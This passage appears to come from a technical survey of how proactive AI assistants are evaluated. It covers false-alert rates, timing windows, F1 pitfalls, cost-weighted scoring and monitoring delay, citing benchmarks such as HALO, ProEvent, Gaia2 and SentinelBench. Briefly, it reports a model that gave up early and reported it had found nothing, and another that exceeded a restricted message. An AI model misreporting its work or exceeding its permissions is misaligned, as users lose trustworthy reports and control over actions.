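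Scoring all eight events brings the false alert back into the results, but the afternoon is still not typical. Suppose the user has nine more afternoons, each with eight events and no need for an alert. Only one of the 80 events now warrants an alert. If the assistant still sends one at one in seven of the other events, it will send about 11 false alerts along with the useful one, for a precision of about 8%. A test made up only of afternoons when a child falls ill would not reveal this low precision.

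StreamVibe's pointwise evaluation samples moments around known help points, and in prefix checkpoint tests such as HALO the tester picks each moment, so both are open to inflation within an episode. The Proactive Agent Research Environment gives the assistant a turn throughout each run, but its scenarios include events that specify the help expected, so they are open to inflation across episodes.

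ProactiveStream avoids much of both problems in its home data, because it includes every segment of 14 consecutive days from each home. Of its 4,539 events, 729 (16%) call for an intervention. The rate is 12% for homes, 12% for software projects and 25% for physical activity. The physical activity data come from HeartSteps, which recorded only about four decision points per person per day, at times when a suggestion to walk might be useful, so these moments had already been selected before anyone labelled them.

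### Counting every event

The most direct remedy is to score the whole stream. Li and colleagues do this from the first event, when the assistant has no memory yet. In their main comparison, their own assistant, running on GPT-5.6 Luna, had the highest overall F1, 52.6%. Two stronger models from the same series raised its F1 on every part of the benchmark. A score of 52.6% is lower than almost every score on ProAgentBench, but always intervening would score only 27.7% here, so the assistant nearly doubled the baseline instead of beating it by three points.

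Some assistants look worse on individual parts of the benchmark. On physical activity, always intervening would score 40.1%, and the five systems that Li and colleagues compared with their own scored between 40.3% and 44.5%. Mem0, a system that extracts and retrieves memories, scored highest of the five. It caught 97.8% of the needs but also spoke at 81.0% of the moments when it should have stayed silent.

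F1 can be misleading at low prevalence too. In the homes, Mem0 sent far fewer alerts, about two or three a day, with a recall of 17.4% and a false positive rate of 7.3%. Always intervening would mean 29 alerts a day, yet its F1 was slightly higher, at 20.9% compared with 20.1% for Mem0. Mem0 missed most needs, but few people would prefer 29 alerts a day.

Whole-stream scoring takes a lot of labelling because someone has to label the quiet events too, as three people did for ProactiveStream. If needs are rare, the recall estimate is also imprecise unless the tester labels many events. At a prevalence of 1%, a stream of 1,000 events contains about ten needs. An assistant that catches eight of the ten has a measured recall of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 94%. Including 100 needs would take about 10,000 labelled events. Scoring every event also doesn't remove inflation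 across episodes if the tester selected the streams because something happened in them.

### Correcting for the real prevalence

A method that takes less work is to measure recall and the false positive rate on a balanced test, then calculate precision using a prevalence measured elsewhere. A balanced test includes enough moments of need to estimate recall well. The method works only if the test moments represent those in real life, which hard negatives do not.

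The tester can fix this by also sampling ordinary moments and recording how common each kind of moment is. Suppose 10% of the moments when the assistant should stay silent resemble real requests, and it speaks at 52% of those and 2% of the rest. (The 10% and 2% are invented.) Its overall false positive rate is then 0.1 × 52% + 0.9 × 2% = 7%. In a day of 1,000 events with ten needs, an assistant with this rate and DeepSeek's recall would send about 70 false alerts rather than the 518 estimated earlier, which is still nearly nine false alerts for each useful one.

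Small samples limit this approach. An assistant that stayed silent at all 33 of the ProactiveBench events that require silence would have a measured false positive rate of zero. By the rule of three (three divided by the number of events), its true rate could still be as high as about 9%. At that rate and a prevalence of 1%, at most about one alert in ten would be warranted, even with perfect recall. A balanced test needs many more events that require silence to show that an assistant is quiet enough for ordinary use.

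The formula also holds only if the assistant behaves the same way when prevalence changes. A developer who knows that needs are rare can make the assistant more cautious, which lowers the false positive rate but also reduces recall somewhat. To predict the new rates by reweighting the old results, the tester needs the assistant's scores as well as its yes-or-no decisions.

### False alerts per day

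Another approach is to count false alerts per hour or per day. This is closer to what the user experiences, and it can reverse a comparison based on false positive rates. The following figures, calculated from the ProactiveStream results, are for the assistant Li and colleagues developed, again running on GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Stream type | Decision points per day | False positive rate | Useful alerts per day | False alerts per day |
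|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical activity | 4 | 46.1% | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Home | 29 | 10.3% | 2.5 | 2.6 |

The assistant's false positive rate is more than four times as high for physical activity as for the homes, but a resident of one of the homes would get nearly twice as many false alerts because the home assistant has more occasions to speak.

An assistant that checks more often needs a much lower false positive rate. According to Liu and colleagues, the demo that accompanies ProactiveBench checks the user's activity every 15 seconds by default, or 240 times an hour. A false positive rate of 1% would then mean 2.4 false alerts an hour, or about 19 in an eight-hour day. The ProAgentBench log contains roughly 43 events an hour that do not involve a language model. If DeepSeek sent an alert at 52% of them, it would send about 22 false alerts an hour, although the caveat about hard negatives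 also applies to this estimate.

Calculating false alerts per day requires a record of elapsed time, including quiet periods, which separate snapshots don't provide. The rate also varies with the user, since someone who gets 300 messages a day will probably receive more false alerts than someone who gets 20, even from the same assistant. An assistant can reach a rate of zero by never speaking, so the rate means little without recall.

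Li and colleagues also report the ratio of interventions to reference opportunities. Their assistant's ratio was 2.15 for physical activity, 1.52 for the homes and 2.24 for the software projects. This ratio can show that an assistant intervenes too often, but it still depends on how often needs arise, and a ratio of 1 does not mean that the interventions came at the right moments.

### Ranking the moments

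Some measures avoid depending on prevalence by testing how well the assistant ranks moments. The most common is *AUC*, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold for speaking changes. It equals the probability that a random moment when help is due gets a higher score than a random moment that calls for silence. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Because each comparison takes one moment from each group, adding more quiet moments of the same kind doesn't change AUC.

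Liu and colleagues used AUC to compare nine triggers on ProactiveBench. Their own trigger scored 0.738 at picking out the events that require an offer, and the best trigger based on a language model scored 0.668. AUC still depends on how the events are labeled. The same trigger scored only 0.639 when the task was to separate the events that require silence from all the others.

A trigger that ranks events well can still fire too often. At its standard threshold of 0.5, Liu and colleagues' trigger fired at 92% of the events where their software found a file, app or other item, and at 59% of the rest. That is about 81% of all test events, although only 24% require an offer. They later adjusted its probabilities, which reduced the average gap between the predicted and observed rates of need for help from 0.336 to 0.227 but did not change the AUC or the decisions at that threshold.

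AUC also averages over every threshold, including many that no user would tolerate. At low prevalence, only the thresholds with very few false positives matter. Suppose the trigger's scores formed two bell curves of equal width, one for each group of events. With an AUC of 0.738, the trigger would catch only about 8% of needs at a false positive rate of 1%. The real scores may have a different shape, so a tester should measure recall directly at the required rate. On a complete stream, the tester could report how many needs an assistant catches when its threshold allows no more than two false alerts a day.

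## Scoring when the assistant intervenes

The error rates discussed so far treat each decision point as a separate yes-or-no question. But an actionable window can span several decision points, and an alert at any of them can meet the need. To score timing on a stream, a tester has to decide which alert meets which need, and how to treat alerts that come slightly early, slightly late or twice.

### Matching alerts to windows

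A simple timing score takes four steps:

1. Set the actionable window of each opportunity. The clinic example has one, from 14:13 to 14:31.
2. Pair alerts with windows one to one. An alert can pair with a window only if it falls inside it, and neither can belong to more than one pair.
3. Count each unpaired alert as a false alert and each unpaired window as a miss.
4. Calculate F1 from the number of pairs (TP), false alerts (FP) and misses (FN):

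F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

*Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for assistants that watch video. When alerts and windows can be paired in several ways, it uses the pairing that matches the most alerts, which matters when windows overlap. Suppose a courier also needed an answer from the user between 14:20 and 14:25, and an assistant sent alerts at 14:22 and 14:28. Pairing the 14:22 alert with the school's window would leave no window for the 14:28 alert. Pairing the 14:22 alert with the courier's window leaves the school's window for the 14:28 alert, so both count.

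The method checks only when an alert occurs, so an alert at 14:15 about the group chat would match the school's window. The tester therefore also has to grade what the assistant says.

Now take three invented assistants that all alert the user about the school:

- A sends an alert at 14:12, after the first missed call but before the voicemail.
- B sends an alert at 14:14 and repeats it at 14:20.
- C sends an alert at 14:33, two minutes after the partner's text.

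Under strict matching, A and C each have one false alert and one miss, so their F1 is 0. B has one matched pair and one false alert, so its F1 is 0.67. Two common changes to the matching rule give very different results.

| Scoring rule | A (14:12) | B (14:14 and 14:20) | C (14:33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict one-to-one matching | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Two-minute tolerance at each end of the window | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
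| Strict window, repeats inside it ignored | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tolerance, and repeats ignored | 1 | 1 | 1 |

B ranks first under strict matching and last with the tolerance. The assistants' behaviour is the same in both cases, so the change in ranking is due to the scoring rule.

Strict F1 also gives A and C the same score as an assistant that never sends an alert. An assistant that sent an alert at all eight events would score higher, at 0.22, because one of its alerts would pair with the window.

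### Early, late and repeated alerts

A tolerance makes sense when nobody can say exactly when a window opens. For example, two careful annotators watching a pot come to the boil might choose moments a second or two apart. In the clinic, however, the voicemail and the partner's text fix both ends of the window to the minute. A can report only that the school rang, and C may send the user to collect a child who is already with the partner. The tolerance still gives A full marks, and C too if an alert exactly two minutes late counts.

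In a separate test by Yang, Liang and colleagues, the user has already said what to watch for, and the system must respond when it happens. Only the first response counts, and it must come within two seconds of a reference moment, before or after. A system that responds too early fails the question even if it responds again at the right moment. Under one-to-one matching, the same two responses would have an F1 of 0.67. Across 250 questions, their timing model was on time in 143, early in 71 and late in 10, and it never responded in the other 26. Two thirds of its errors were early responses.

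For tests with a small robot, the same researchers measure how many seconds the response is from the reference time, whether early or late. If the reference time in the clinic were 14:13, A's alert and B's first alert would both be one minute off, and C's would be 20 minutes off. A and B would therefore score the same, although A acted before it had the evidence.

A tester can also give more credit for help that comes earlier within the window. PAUC, a measure that Yang, Liang and colleagues take from an earlier video benchmark, does this and also grades the content. At their setting, the score for a single correct answer falls steadily from 1 as the window opens to 0.625 as it closes. Silence scores 0.25, and a wrong answer with no later correction scores at most 0.125. In the clinic example, a correct alert at 14:14 would score about 0.98 and one at 14:30 about 0.65. PAUC ignores responses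 outside the window, so a tester has to report false alerts separately.

Repeated alerts are similarly hard to score. If the tester ignores repeats, an assistant that sends an alert every minute from 14:13 to 14:31 gets a perfect score. If every repeat counts as a false alert, the assistant loses marks for trying again when the user has not noticed the first alert. ProactiveStream treats silence as correct once an intervention has covered a need, which suits a replay but marks even a reasonable second attempt as wrong. Reporting repeats separately avoids having to decide how many equal one irrelevant alert.

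### ESTP-F1 and the width of the window

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Eyes Wide Open*, built partial credit into F1 itself. Their benchmark, ESTP-Bench, has 2,264 questions about first-person videos of activities such as cooking and shopping. The user asks a question before the answer is visible, and the system must reply once the evidence appears. Each question has an average of 3.96 windows in which a reply is valid. Their score, ESTP-F1, replaces the count of correct responses with a sum of graded credits:

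ESTP-F1 = 2ΣS / (2ΣS + FP + FN)

S is the credit earned for one window, based on the answer's quality and timing. FP and FN are false alerts and misses, as before.

If FP and FN count only whole errors, partial credit lowers the score under this formula only when the system also makes a false alert or a miss. Suppose a system answers the only question at a poor moment and earns a credit of 0.5, with no false alerts or misses. Its score is 1 / (1 + 0 + 0) = 1, the same as for a perfect answer. Dividing 2ΣS by the number of responses plus the number of windows would fix this. The result is 0.5 in this example, and it equals ordinary F1 when every credit is 0 or 1.

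The best system, which Zhang and colleagues trained, scored 34.7 out of 100, and the best of the others scored 22.9. Most of the systems that caught more windows also sent more unnecessary responses.

Scores were much higher on two of the 14 question types: questions about what the user should do next and questions that test understanding of the task. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the windows for these questions, which cover a much larger share of the video, so a reply is more likely to fall inside them. CLIP, a model that compares images with text but cannot write an answer, scored 51.3 on the next-action questions and below 10 on each of the other 12 types. Its replies received no marks for quality, so the 51.3 came from timing alone.

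Wide windows don't guarantee high scores. CLIP scored only 3.8 on another type of question that also had wide windows but depended on earlier parts of the conversation. Still, a tester should calculate how well random timing would do. The clinic afternoon lasts 50 minutes and its window lasts 18, so a single alert at a random moment has a 36% chance of falling inside it.

### Unmatched responses per minute

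F1 can also hide how often a system speaks. Yang, Liang and colleagues built ProAgent, which is unrelated to ProAgentBench. A small timing model watches the video and decides several times a second whether to speak, and a larger model then writes the response. They tested the system on 200 videos under two conditions. In one, it receives a specific question, such as what is happening with the white car. In the other, it receives only a role, such as a driving assistant that should attend to traffic and safety. Both conditions use the same windows.

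The table gives results for the role condition. An unmatched response is one that the scorer could not pair with a window.

| System | F1 | Unmatched responses per minute |
|---|---|---|
| ProAgent | 33.5% | 0.18 |
| LiveStar | 32.0% | 7.65 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.6 | 28.7% | 19.48 |
| ProAgent with an untrained timing model | 28.7% | 0.62 |
| Claude | 27.9% | 1.53 |
| GPT-6 | 25.7% | 1.32 |
| Dispider | 1.1% | 0.05 |

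LiveStar, an existing system for live video, came within two points of ProAgent on F1 but sent more than 40 times as many unmatched responses. It presumably made up for them by catching more windows. MiniCPM-V-4.6 had the same F1 as ProAgent with an untrained timing model, but a user would hardly consider the two equally good, because MiniCPM-V-4.6 sent an unmatched response about every three seconds and ProAgent sent one every minute and a half.

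Dispider had the fewest unmatched responses, but only because it rarely produced anything useful. Its PAUC was 0.238, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by never responding.

ProAgent's 0.18 false alerts a minute is about 11 an hour, which would be far too many for a phone assistant. Counting false alerts per hour is the remedy discussed earlier for inflated prevalence, but the researchers chose videos in which something worth mentioning happens, so the rate during an ordinary hour might be lower.

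Some unmatched responses may also have been helpful. The windows come from the original questions, and Yang, Liang and colleagues acknowledge that these windows don't cover every useful intervention for a given role. If the question was about preparing an avocado, a cooking assistant's warning about smoking oil would count as unmatched. This makes the role condition a harsher test than it looks. With specific questions, where the windows fit the task better, ProAgent's F1 rose to 42.4% and its unmatched responses fell to 0.04 a minute. ProAgent was also told what to look for in that condition, so the better fit explains only part of the gain.

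### ProEvent: late updates and cancelled plans

ProEvent tests an assistant that keeps a timetable by reading chats. It scores the assistant at fixed time steps instead of over windows measured in seconds. Li, Pan and Wang report a false detection rate, which is the false positive rate across steps, and a missed need rate, which is the share of steps requiring a change where the assistant made none.

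The scoring ignores delay within a step but can count a delay of one step as two errors. If a friend moves dinner to 20:00 and the assistant updates the timetable one step late, it misses a need at the first step and, if nothing else has changed, makes a false detection at the second. C's late alert in the clinic example likewise counts as both a false alert and a miss. The researchers also stop tracking an appointment after the first error, so a late correction does not improve the score.

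GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, produced a completely correct timetable in 26.7% of cases, compared with 27.2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 90.5% for people. The models' scores are low partly because one wrong detail in one appointment makes the whole timetable wrong. GPT-5.1 got 57.3% of individual appointments right. If its errors were independent, it would get two appointments both right about a third of the time.

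Most models changed the timetable far too often, while people never changed it when no change was required. DeepSeek-V3.2 made a change at 96.5% of the steps that required none (its false detection rate), but missed only 21.9% of the steps that required one. Prompting it to reason first about whether to respond cut its false detection rate to 26.5%. These figures come from the paper's results table, and its text gives a smaller drop.

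Cancellations were especially difficult because people often cancel plans indirectly. DeepSeek-V3.2 detected 54.1% of the cancellations, but only 38.4% of its deletions were correct. DeepSeek-R1 detected only 47.3% of the cancellations, but 97.1% of its deletions were correct. For GPT-5.1, 77.1% of deletions were correct.

In one published error, a user named Jerry says he will no longer attend an activity. The assistant should delete the activity from his timetable, but it removes him from the list of participants and leaves the activity in place. An assistant that relied on this timetable could later send Jerry a correctly timed reminder for an activity he no longer plans to attend.

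### The cost of a false alert

Matching rules give every false alert the same weight, whether it interrupts a film or a medical examination. A tester can instead assign a benefit *b* to warranted help and a cost *c* to a false alert, both measured against staying silent. If the probability of a need is *p*, an intervention has an expected value of *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*. It is worth making when this is above zero, which means when

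p > c / (b + c)

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applies this reasoning to software assistants. Horvitz assigns a value to each of four outcomes, depending on whether the system acts and whether the user has the goal it suspects. Plotted against the probability of the goal, the expected values of acting and not acting are straight lines that cross at a threshold he calls *p\**, above which the system should act. In his terms, *b* is the gain from acting when the user has the goal, and *c* is the loss from acting when the user does not. Setting the two expected values equal gives the formula above.

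Horvitz's example is LookOut, a program that read the user's email and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule an appointment. Depending on that probability and how much each option was expected to help or hinder the user, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in a proposed appointment. Asking is a useful middle option because a needless question usually disrupts the user less than a needless action.

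The threshold can justify an alert that would be too early under a fixed window. Suppose telling a parent about a sick child does 20 times as much good as a false alert does harm. The threshold is then 1/21, or about 5%. If one in ten unexplained calls from the school is urgent, A was right to send an alert at 14:12. But the user had asked for silence. If that makes a false alert five times as harmful, the threshold rises to 5/25, or 20%, and A should have waited.

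The formula allows only two choices, acting now or not acting at all. At 14:12 the assistant could also wait a minute to see whether the school leaves a message, which would do little harm and might make it clear whether to act. Horvitz recognises this option, and his design principles include weighing the benefits and drawbacks of deferring an action until it is less distracting.

To score a whole stream this way, the tester adds *b* for each need the assistant meets and subtracts *c* for each false alert. With a strict window, *b* = 10 and *c* = 1, B scores 9, A and C each score −1, and a silent assistant scores 0. Unlike F1, this score shows that A and C did worse than the silent assistant.

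F1 also has a threshold, but it depends on the assistant's score rather than on how bad false alerts and missed needs are for the user. F1 equals twice the number of pairs divided by the number of alerts plus the number of windows. An extra alert with a probability *p* of catching a new window adds 1 to the denominator and an average of 2*p* to the numerator, so it raises the expected F1 whenever *p* is greater than half the current F1. For an assistant with an F1 of 32%, like LiveStar, the threshold is 16%, as if a caught need were worth about five false alerts. At an F1 of 80%, the threshold is 40%, and a caught need is worth only 1.5 false alerts. Developers who optimise for F1 therefore have an incentive to make weak assistants speak more readily than strong ones.

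The main objection to cost-weighted scoring is that someone has to choose *b* and *c*. Suppose a stream contains ten needs. One assistant catches eight and sends 20 false alerts, while another catches five and sends two. The first scores higher only if *b* is more than six times *c*. A tester can report that break-even ratio and let readers decide whether the ratio for their users is higher or lower.

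### HALO: people judge the timing

In HALO, published in October 2026, Pei and colleagues asked people to judge each response instead of calculating a score from fixed windows. The test has 400 scenarios about 50 invented people. Each scenario contains four to six events and one need, which can be a missing prerequisite, a blocked task, a risk or an optional benefit. A language model wrote the scenarios and was instructed to include at least one point when help would be too early and a later one when it would be too late.

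HALO is a prefix checkpoint test, so the software resets the apps and replays the events before each response. Ten models each generated two responses per scenario, 8,000 in total. Twenty annotators judged whether each response was acceptable and, if not, what was wrong with its timing and extent. Percentages in the table are shares of each model's 800 responses.

| Model | No intervention | Premature | Belated | Acceptable |
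|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30.1% | 10.5% | 3.8% | 72.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 31.8% | 10.9% | 3.9% | 69.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 3.6% | 21.4% | 6.9% | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2.6% | 24.3% | 8.3% | 56.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.9% | 27.6% | 6.1% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.4% | 25.4% | 7.9% | 55.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.9% | 23.9% | 7.8% | 54.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.5% | 26.3% | 9.4% | 51.8% |
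| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.6% | 22.5% | 7.8% | 41.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0% | 27.8% | 13.8% | 30.4% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest acceptability, at 72.88%. Annotators rejected 3,575 responses in all, of which 2,188 (61.20%) were over-proactive, meaning they came too early or did too much. Premature responses alone accounted for about half of all rejections.

Premature help was almost three times as common as belated help, but this ratio largely reflects the mix of checkpoints. Qwen3.8-27B intervened in all but three of its 800 responses, almost regardless of timing, and its premature responses outnumbered its belated ones by about three to one. This suggests that the test contained about three times as many checkpoints before the useful window as after it. With more late checkpoints, the ratio would fall. The evidence that most models intervene when they should wait is stronger, because the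 two models with the highest acceptability stayed silent far more often than most others, and their rates of premature help were less than half those of most others.

A model that stays silent more often may score better or worse than one that intervenes more. Pei and colleagues compared two Gemini models at 623 shared checkpoints. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened 28.9 percentage points more often than 3.8 Flash. It gained 5.9 points from acceptable interventions but lost 20.7 from acceptable silence. Between two Qwen models, however, the one that intervened more often scored 14.4 points higher. The models in each pair differ in other ways, so neither comparison isolates the effect of speaking more.

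Good timing did not guarantee acceptable help. Among 991 well-timed interventions that were rejected, 53% of the reminders offered too little help, while 76% of the actions that changed something for the user did too much. In one scenario, the assistant had permission to send a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen3.8-27B sent that message, which the annotator accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 found the same restriction but added a name, a place and a request, and the annotator rejected its message as excessive. Scoring by windows alone would give both responses the same result.

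### Who sets the window

These tests define their windows differently. For ESTP-Bench, annotators set the windows by visible changes, such as the start or end of an activity, and two people checked each window. ProEvent takes the right step from its pipeline's record of appointments. HALO has no explicit boundaries, so the annotator decides case by case whether a response came too early or too late.

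*Jarvis* (Hiraki et al., 2026) plants errors in discussions to establish when an assistant should intervene. The assistant reads a document before joining a meeting and speaks up if the group misses or misstates a fact in it. The test set contains 4,320 planted events in 180 synthetic discussions, including errors that the participants correct themselves. Interrupting immediately would prevent these self-corrections, so the assistant waits to see whether a problem persists. It stayed silent in 97% of the cases where participants had corrected an error or answered their own question, and 98% of its interventions came within two or three turns of the event. In live meetings with 23 people, 85% of its interventions came within two turns of the problem. Planted errors make the timing easy to check, but the method suits facts in a document better than needs that depend on someone's priorities.

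Annotators agree well when they can check an answer against a record. Two annotators checked whether ProEvent's reference answers matched the chats, and they agreed in every case they examined. Judging whether help is timely and appropriate is harder. Only one annotator judged each HALO response, so agreement between annotators can't be measured. The same annotator judged all ten models in a scenario, which makes the comparison between models fairer but doesn't show whether another person would have chosen the same window.

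Disagreement between reviewers at an earlier stage of HALO's construction is a reason for caution about verdicts from one person. Two reviewers checked each of 400 scenarios for its timing, evidence and causal logic, and for whether suitable help was possible. Both approved 214, neither approved 21, and they split on the other 165, so they agreed 59% of the time. Reviewers approved 74% of scenarios on average, and two people approving at random at that rate would have agreed about 62% of the time. The reviewers' first judgements were therefore no more consistent than chance. However, they were judging whole scenarios, not just timing. The final set is also probably better than the 59% agreement suggests, because a third reviewer settled the split cases and the researchers revised 111 scenarios.

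Language models are not yet a good substitute for human annotators. Pei and colleagues trained a small model on 7,600 of the human verdicts and tested it on the other 400. It matched the annotators 56% of the time. A model that accepted every response would have matched about 55% of the verdicts in the full dataset. Training also made the small model worse at identifying timing errors.

None of these methods accounts for the preferences of the person who would receive the alert, which can change the window. Some parents want to hear about any missed call from the school, even in a doctor's waiting room, so A's alert at 14:12 would suit them. Others would want to know at 14:33 that their child is ill, even though the partner has already collected her. C's alert would be useful to them if it reported both facts. A tester could ask users in advance how they want such cases handled and set each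 person's windows to match. Where that is impractical, scoring the same decisions with several plausible windows would at least show whether the ranking depends on the choice of window.

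## Response delay and the cost of constant monitoring

An assistant needs time to turn an event into an alert. In the clinic example, the voicemail arrives at 14:13, but the parent sees nothing until the assistant has noticed the message, decided that it matters, written an alert and put it on the screen. This delay has four parts:

- *Waiting for the next check.* If the assistant looks at the phone every *T* seconds, an event at a random moment waits *T*/2 seconds on average and *T* seconds at most. An assistant that the phone wakes for every event avoids this wait.
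- *Queueing.* An event that arrives while the assistant is still processing an earlier one has to wait its turn.
- *Inference.* The model reads the evidence, decides whether to intervene and, if so, writes the message.
- *Delivery.* The alert travels to the phone, and the user has to see it.

How much a delay matters depends on the actionable window. A ten-second delay makes little difference to a parent with 18 minutes to act, but it would be too late in the test by Yang, Liang and colleagues, which requires a video assistant to respond within two seconds. A snapshot test measures none of the four parts, because a model gets the same mark whether it answers in one second or ten minutes.

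More frequent checks shorten the first part but cost more. Suppose each check costs one cent (an invented price). An assistant that checks every 15 seconds makes 240 checks an hour, which cost $2.40, and an event waits 7.5 seconds on average. With a check every five minutes, the cost falls to 12 cents an hour and the average wait rises to two and a half minutes. The hourly cost multiplied by the average wait is the same for every interval, so changing the interval lowers one only by raising the other. If each check is cheaper, a tester or developer can reduce both.

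### A clock that stops while the model thinks

Like a snapshot, a replay can leave out delay entirely. In the simple replay loop described earlier, simulated time stops until the model answers. A model that spends two minutes on the voicemail still gets credit for an alert at 14:13, and nothing else happens on the phone in the meantime. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey of robotic systems, notes that many tests of agents pause the world this way. It argues that a fair comparison in a world that keeps moving must count each system's reaction time.

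With a running clock, the same alert would go out at 14:15, and the model would have to deal with anything that had arrived in the meantime. But the score would then depend on the hardware and the network as well as the model, so an outage at the company that hosts the model could be mistaken for slow processing by the model itself.

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) measures how the two clocks compare. Its benchmark simulates a phone with 12 apps, using a platform from *ARE* (2025) that lets events change the apps while the assistant is working. A set of 160 scenarios tests timing. In one, the user asks the assistant to find out which colleague is ordering a cab, and to order one itself if nobody has replied after three minutes. An action is on time if it comes between 5 seconds before and 25 seconds after the reference time. Because the user requests each task, these scenarios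 don't test whether the assistant can notice an unstated need.

By default, the software pauses the simulation during each call to the model, then moves the clock forward to account for the time the model took to generate its answer. This way, generation time counts in the simulation, but outages and rate limits don't distort the result. In a second mode, called "instant", generation takes no simulated time.

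Claude Sonnet 4 completed 8.1% of the time-sensitive scenarios with the clock running and 26.7% with it paused. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, completed 0.0% and 34.4%. A tester who used only the paused clock would have picked the wrong model for this job, because GPT-5 leads by almost eight points in that test but comes last when the clock is running. Both models date from 2025, and a newer one might be fast enough to avoid the problem.

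Results for GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning, all with the running clock, show the same conflict between thinking and punctuality.

| Reasoning level | Success on long sequences of actions | Success on time-sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

With more reasoning, the model's success rate more than doubled on tasks that require many correct actions, but its already low success rate on time-sensitive tasks fell to zero. Froger and colleagues conclude that assistants should think longer only when a task requires it.

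GPT-5 still failed about two thirds of the time-sensitive scenarios when generation took no time, so slow generation was not the only problem. Letting GPT-5 (low) call several tools at once made it finish these scenarios an average of 207 seconds sooner, but its success rate went from 2.3% to 1.0%, a difference small enough to be chance. Acting sooner does not help if the action still misses its window, for example by arriving one minute late instead of four for a 30-second window.

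### Sleeping and waiting on live web pages

*SentinelBench*, published in June 2026, tests assistants on live web pages that replay scripted events in real time. Its 100 tasks use ten imitation web applications, such as email, a job site and a stock-trading service. In one task, the user asks the assistant to watch the jobs page and apply for a new role if it mentions Kubernetes, a software tool. The relevant event comes at a random point in a ten-minute run, except in 20 tasks where it never comes and the assistant has to keep watching until the end.

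The benchmark records whether the assistant completes the task, the cost of the model calls, and the reaction time. Reaction time runs from the moment the condition becomes true to the moment the assistant reports that it has finished, so it includes time for any work the task requires.

The researchers gave the same browsing assistant one of two tools. With *sleep*, the model waits for a number of seconds it chooses, then looks at the page again. With *wait_for*, it states a condition, such as the arrival of a new email. A small program then copies the text of the page once a second and compares it with the original copy. The program calls a language model only when it finds a new change, to check whether the change meets the condition. It also reloads the page from time to time and limits how often it calls the model.

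| Model and tool | Run length | Tasks completed | Median cost per task | Median reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, wait_for | 10 min | 75% | $0.23 | 51.7 s |
| GPT-5.4, sleep | 10 min | 68% | $1.17 | 42.3 s |
| GPT-4o, wait_for | 10 min | 48% | $0.13 | 22.8 s |
| GPT-4o, sleep | 10 min | 46% | $0.29 | 48.6 s |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, wait_for | 10 min | 48% | $0.01 | 60.1 s |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, sleep | 10 min | 49% | $0.02 | 123.8 s |
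| GPT-5.4, wait_for | 40 min | 69% | $0.48 | 54.8 s |
| GPT-5.4, sleep | 40 min | 56% | $4.65 | 38.9 s |

Using *sleep* was expensive because the assistants paused for only five or ten seconds at a time, or not at all. GPT-5.4 made a median of 19.5 tool calls per task with *sleep* and 6 with *wait_for*. When the researchers stretched the tasks to as long as 40 minutes, the median cost quadrupled with *sleep* and roughly doubled with *wait_for*. The most expensive task with *sleep* cost $31.15. An assistant that monitors a phone all day would have to run for much longer than 40 minutes.

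The tools also led to different mistakes. With *sleep*, GPT-5.4 sometimes gave up early and reported that it had found nothing. It passed 70% of the tasks in which the event never came, compared with 95% with *wait_for*. With *wait_for*, it was slightly more likely to miss an event. On tasks where it had to act on the page, such as opening conversations to look for an attachment, it completed 60% with *sleep* and 50% with *wait_for*. A change inside an unopened conversation may not appear in the text that *wait_for* compares.

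The reaction times call for some caution because they cover only completed tasks, and the two tools did not complete the same ones. Most conditions in the benchmark also stay true once met, so an assistant can respond minutes late and still pass. In the clinic, where the need ends at 14:31, an assistant that responded after that would fail. *SentinelBench* lists short-lived conditions and more realistic event timing as future work.

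An assistant can avoid monitoring if it can work out in advance when something will happen. *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang et al., 2025) tests this in a simulated smart home that updates its devices and room conditions in steps of a tenth of a second and can run faster than real time. If asked to turn off the kitchen lights when the dishwasher finishes, the assistant should read the dishwasher's remaining time and schedule the lights to turn off then. GPT-4.1 had the highest overall success rate of the 11 models, at 54%. It completed 46% of the feasible tasks of this type, compared with 84% of feasible direct commands, such as setting a fan to full speed. Scheduling avoids repeated checks, but the assistant will act at the wrong time if it miscalculates or if someone stops the dishwasher halfway.

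### A trigger without a language model

*wait_for* saves money by using a simple program to detect changes, but it still calls a language model for each one. Liu and colleagues' small trigger decides when help is due without a language model. It represents computer activity as a graph whose nodes are events and the files, applications, web addresses and searches that appear in them. Each event is linked to these items and to the events before and after it, so ten edits to the same file all link to one file node. The trigger passes information along the links three times, then produces a probability that help is due and a relevance score for each item connected to the current event.

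The researchers compared this graph model with language models used as triggers. Two of these produced a yes or no in a single pass, without generating any text for the user. Another generated a suggested task first, and an empty suggestion counted as a no. The AUC figures measure how well each model identifies the events that require an offer. The last column is calculated for a check every 15 seconds.

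| Trigger | AUC | Time per event, server | Time per event, laptop | Laptop computing time per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph model | 0.738 | 11.13 ms | 13.99 ms | 3.4 s |
| Qwen3-0.6B, yes or no | 0.668 | 40.4 ms | 162.3 ms | 39 s |
| Qwen3-8B, yes or no | 0.644 | 78.6 ms | 1,156.8 ms | 4.6 min |
| Qwen3-0.6B, task written first | 0.505 | 3,927 ms | 11,966 ms | 48 min |

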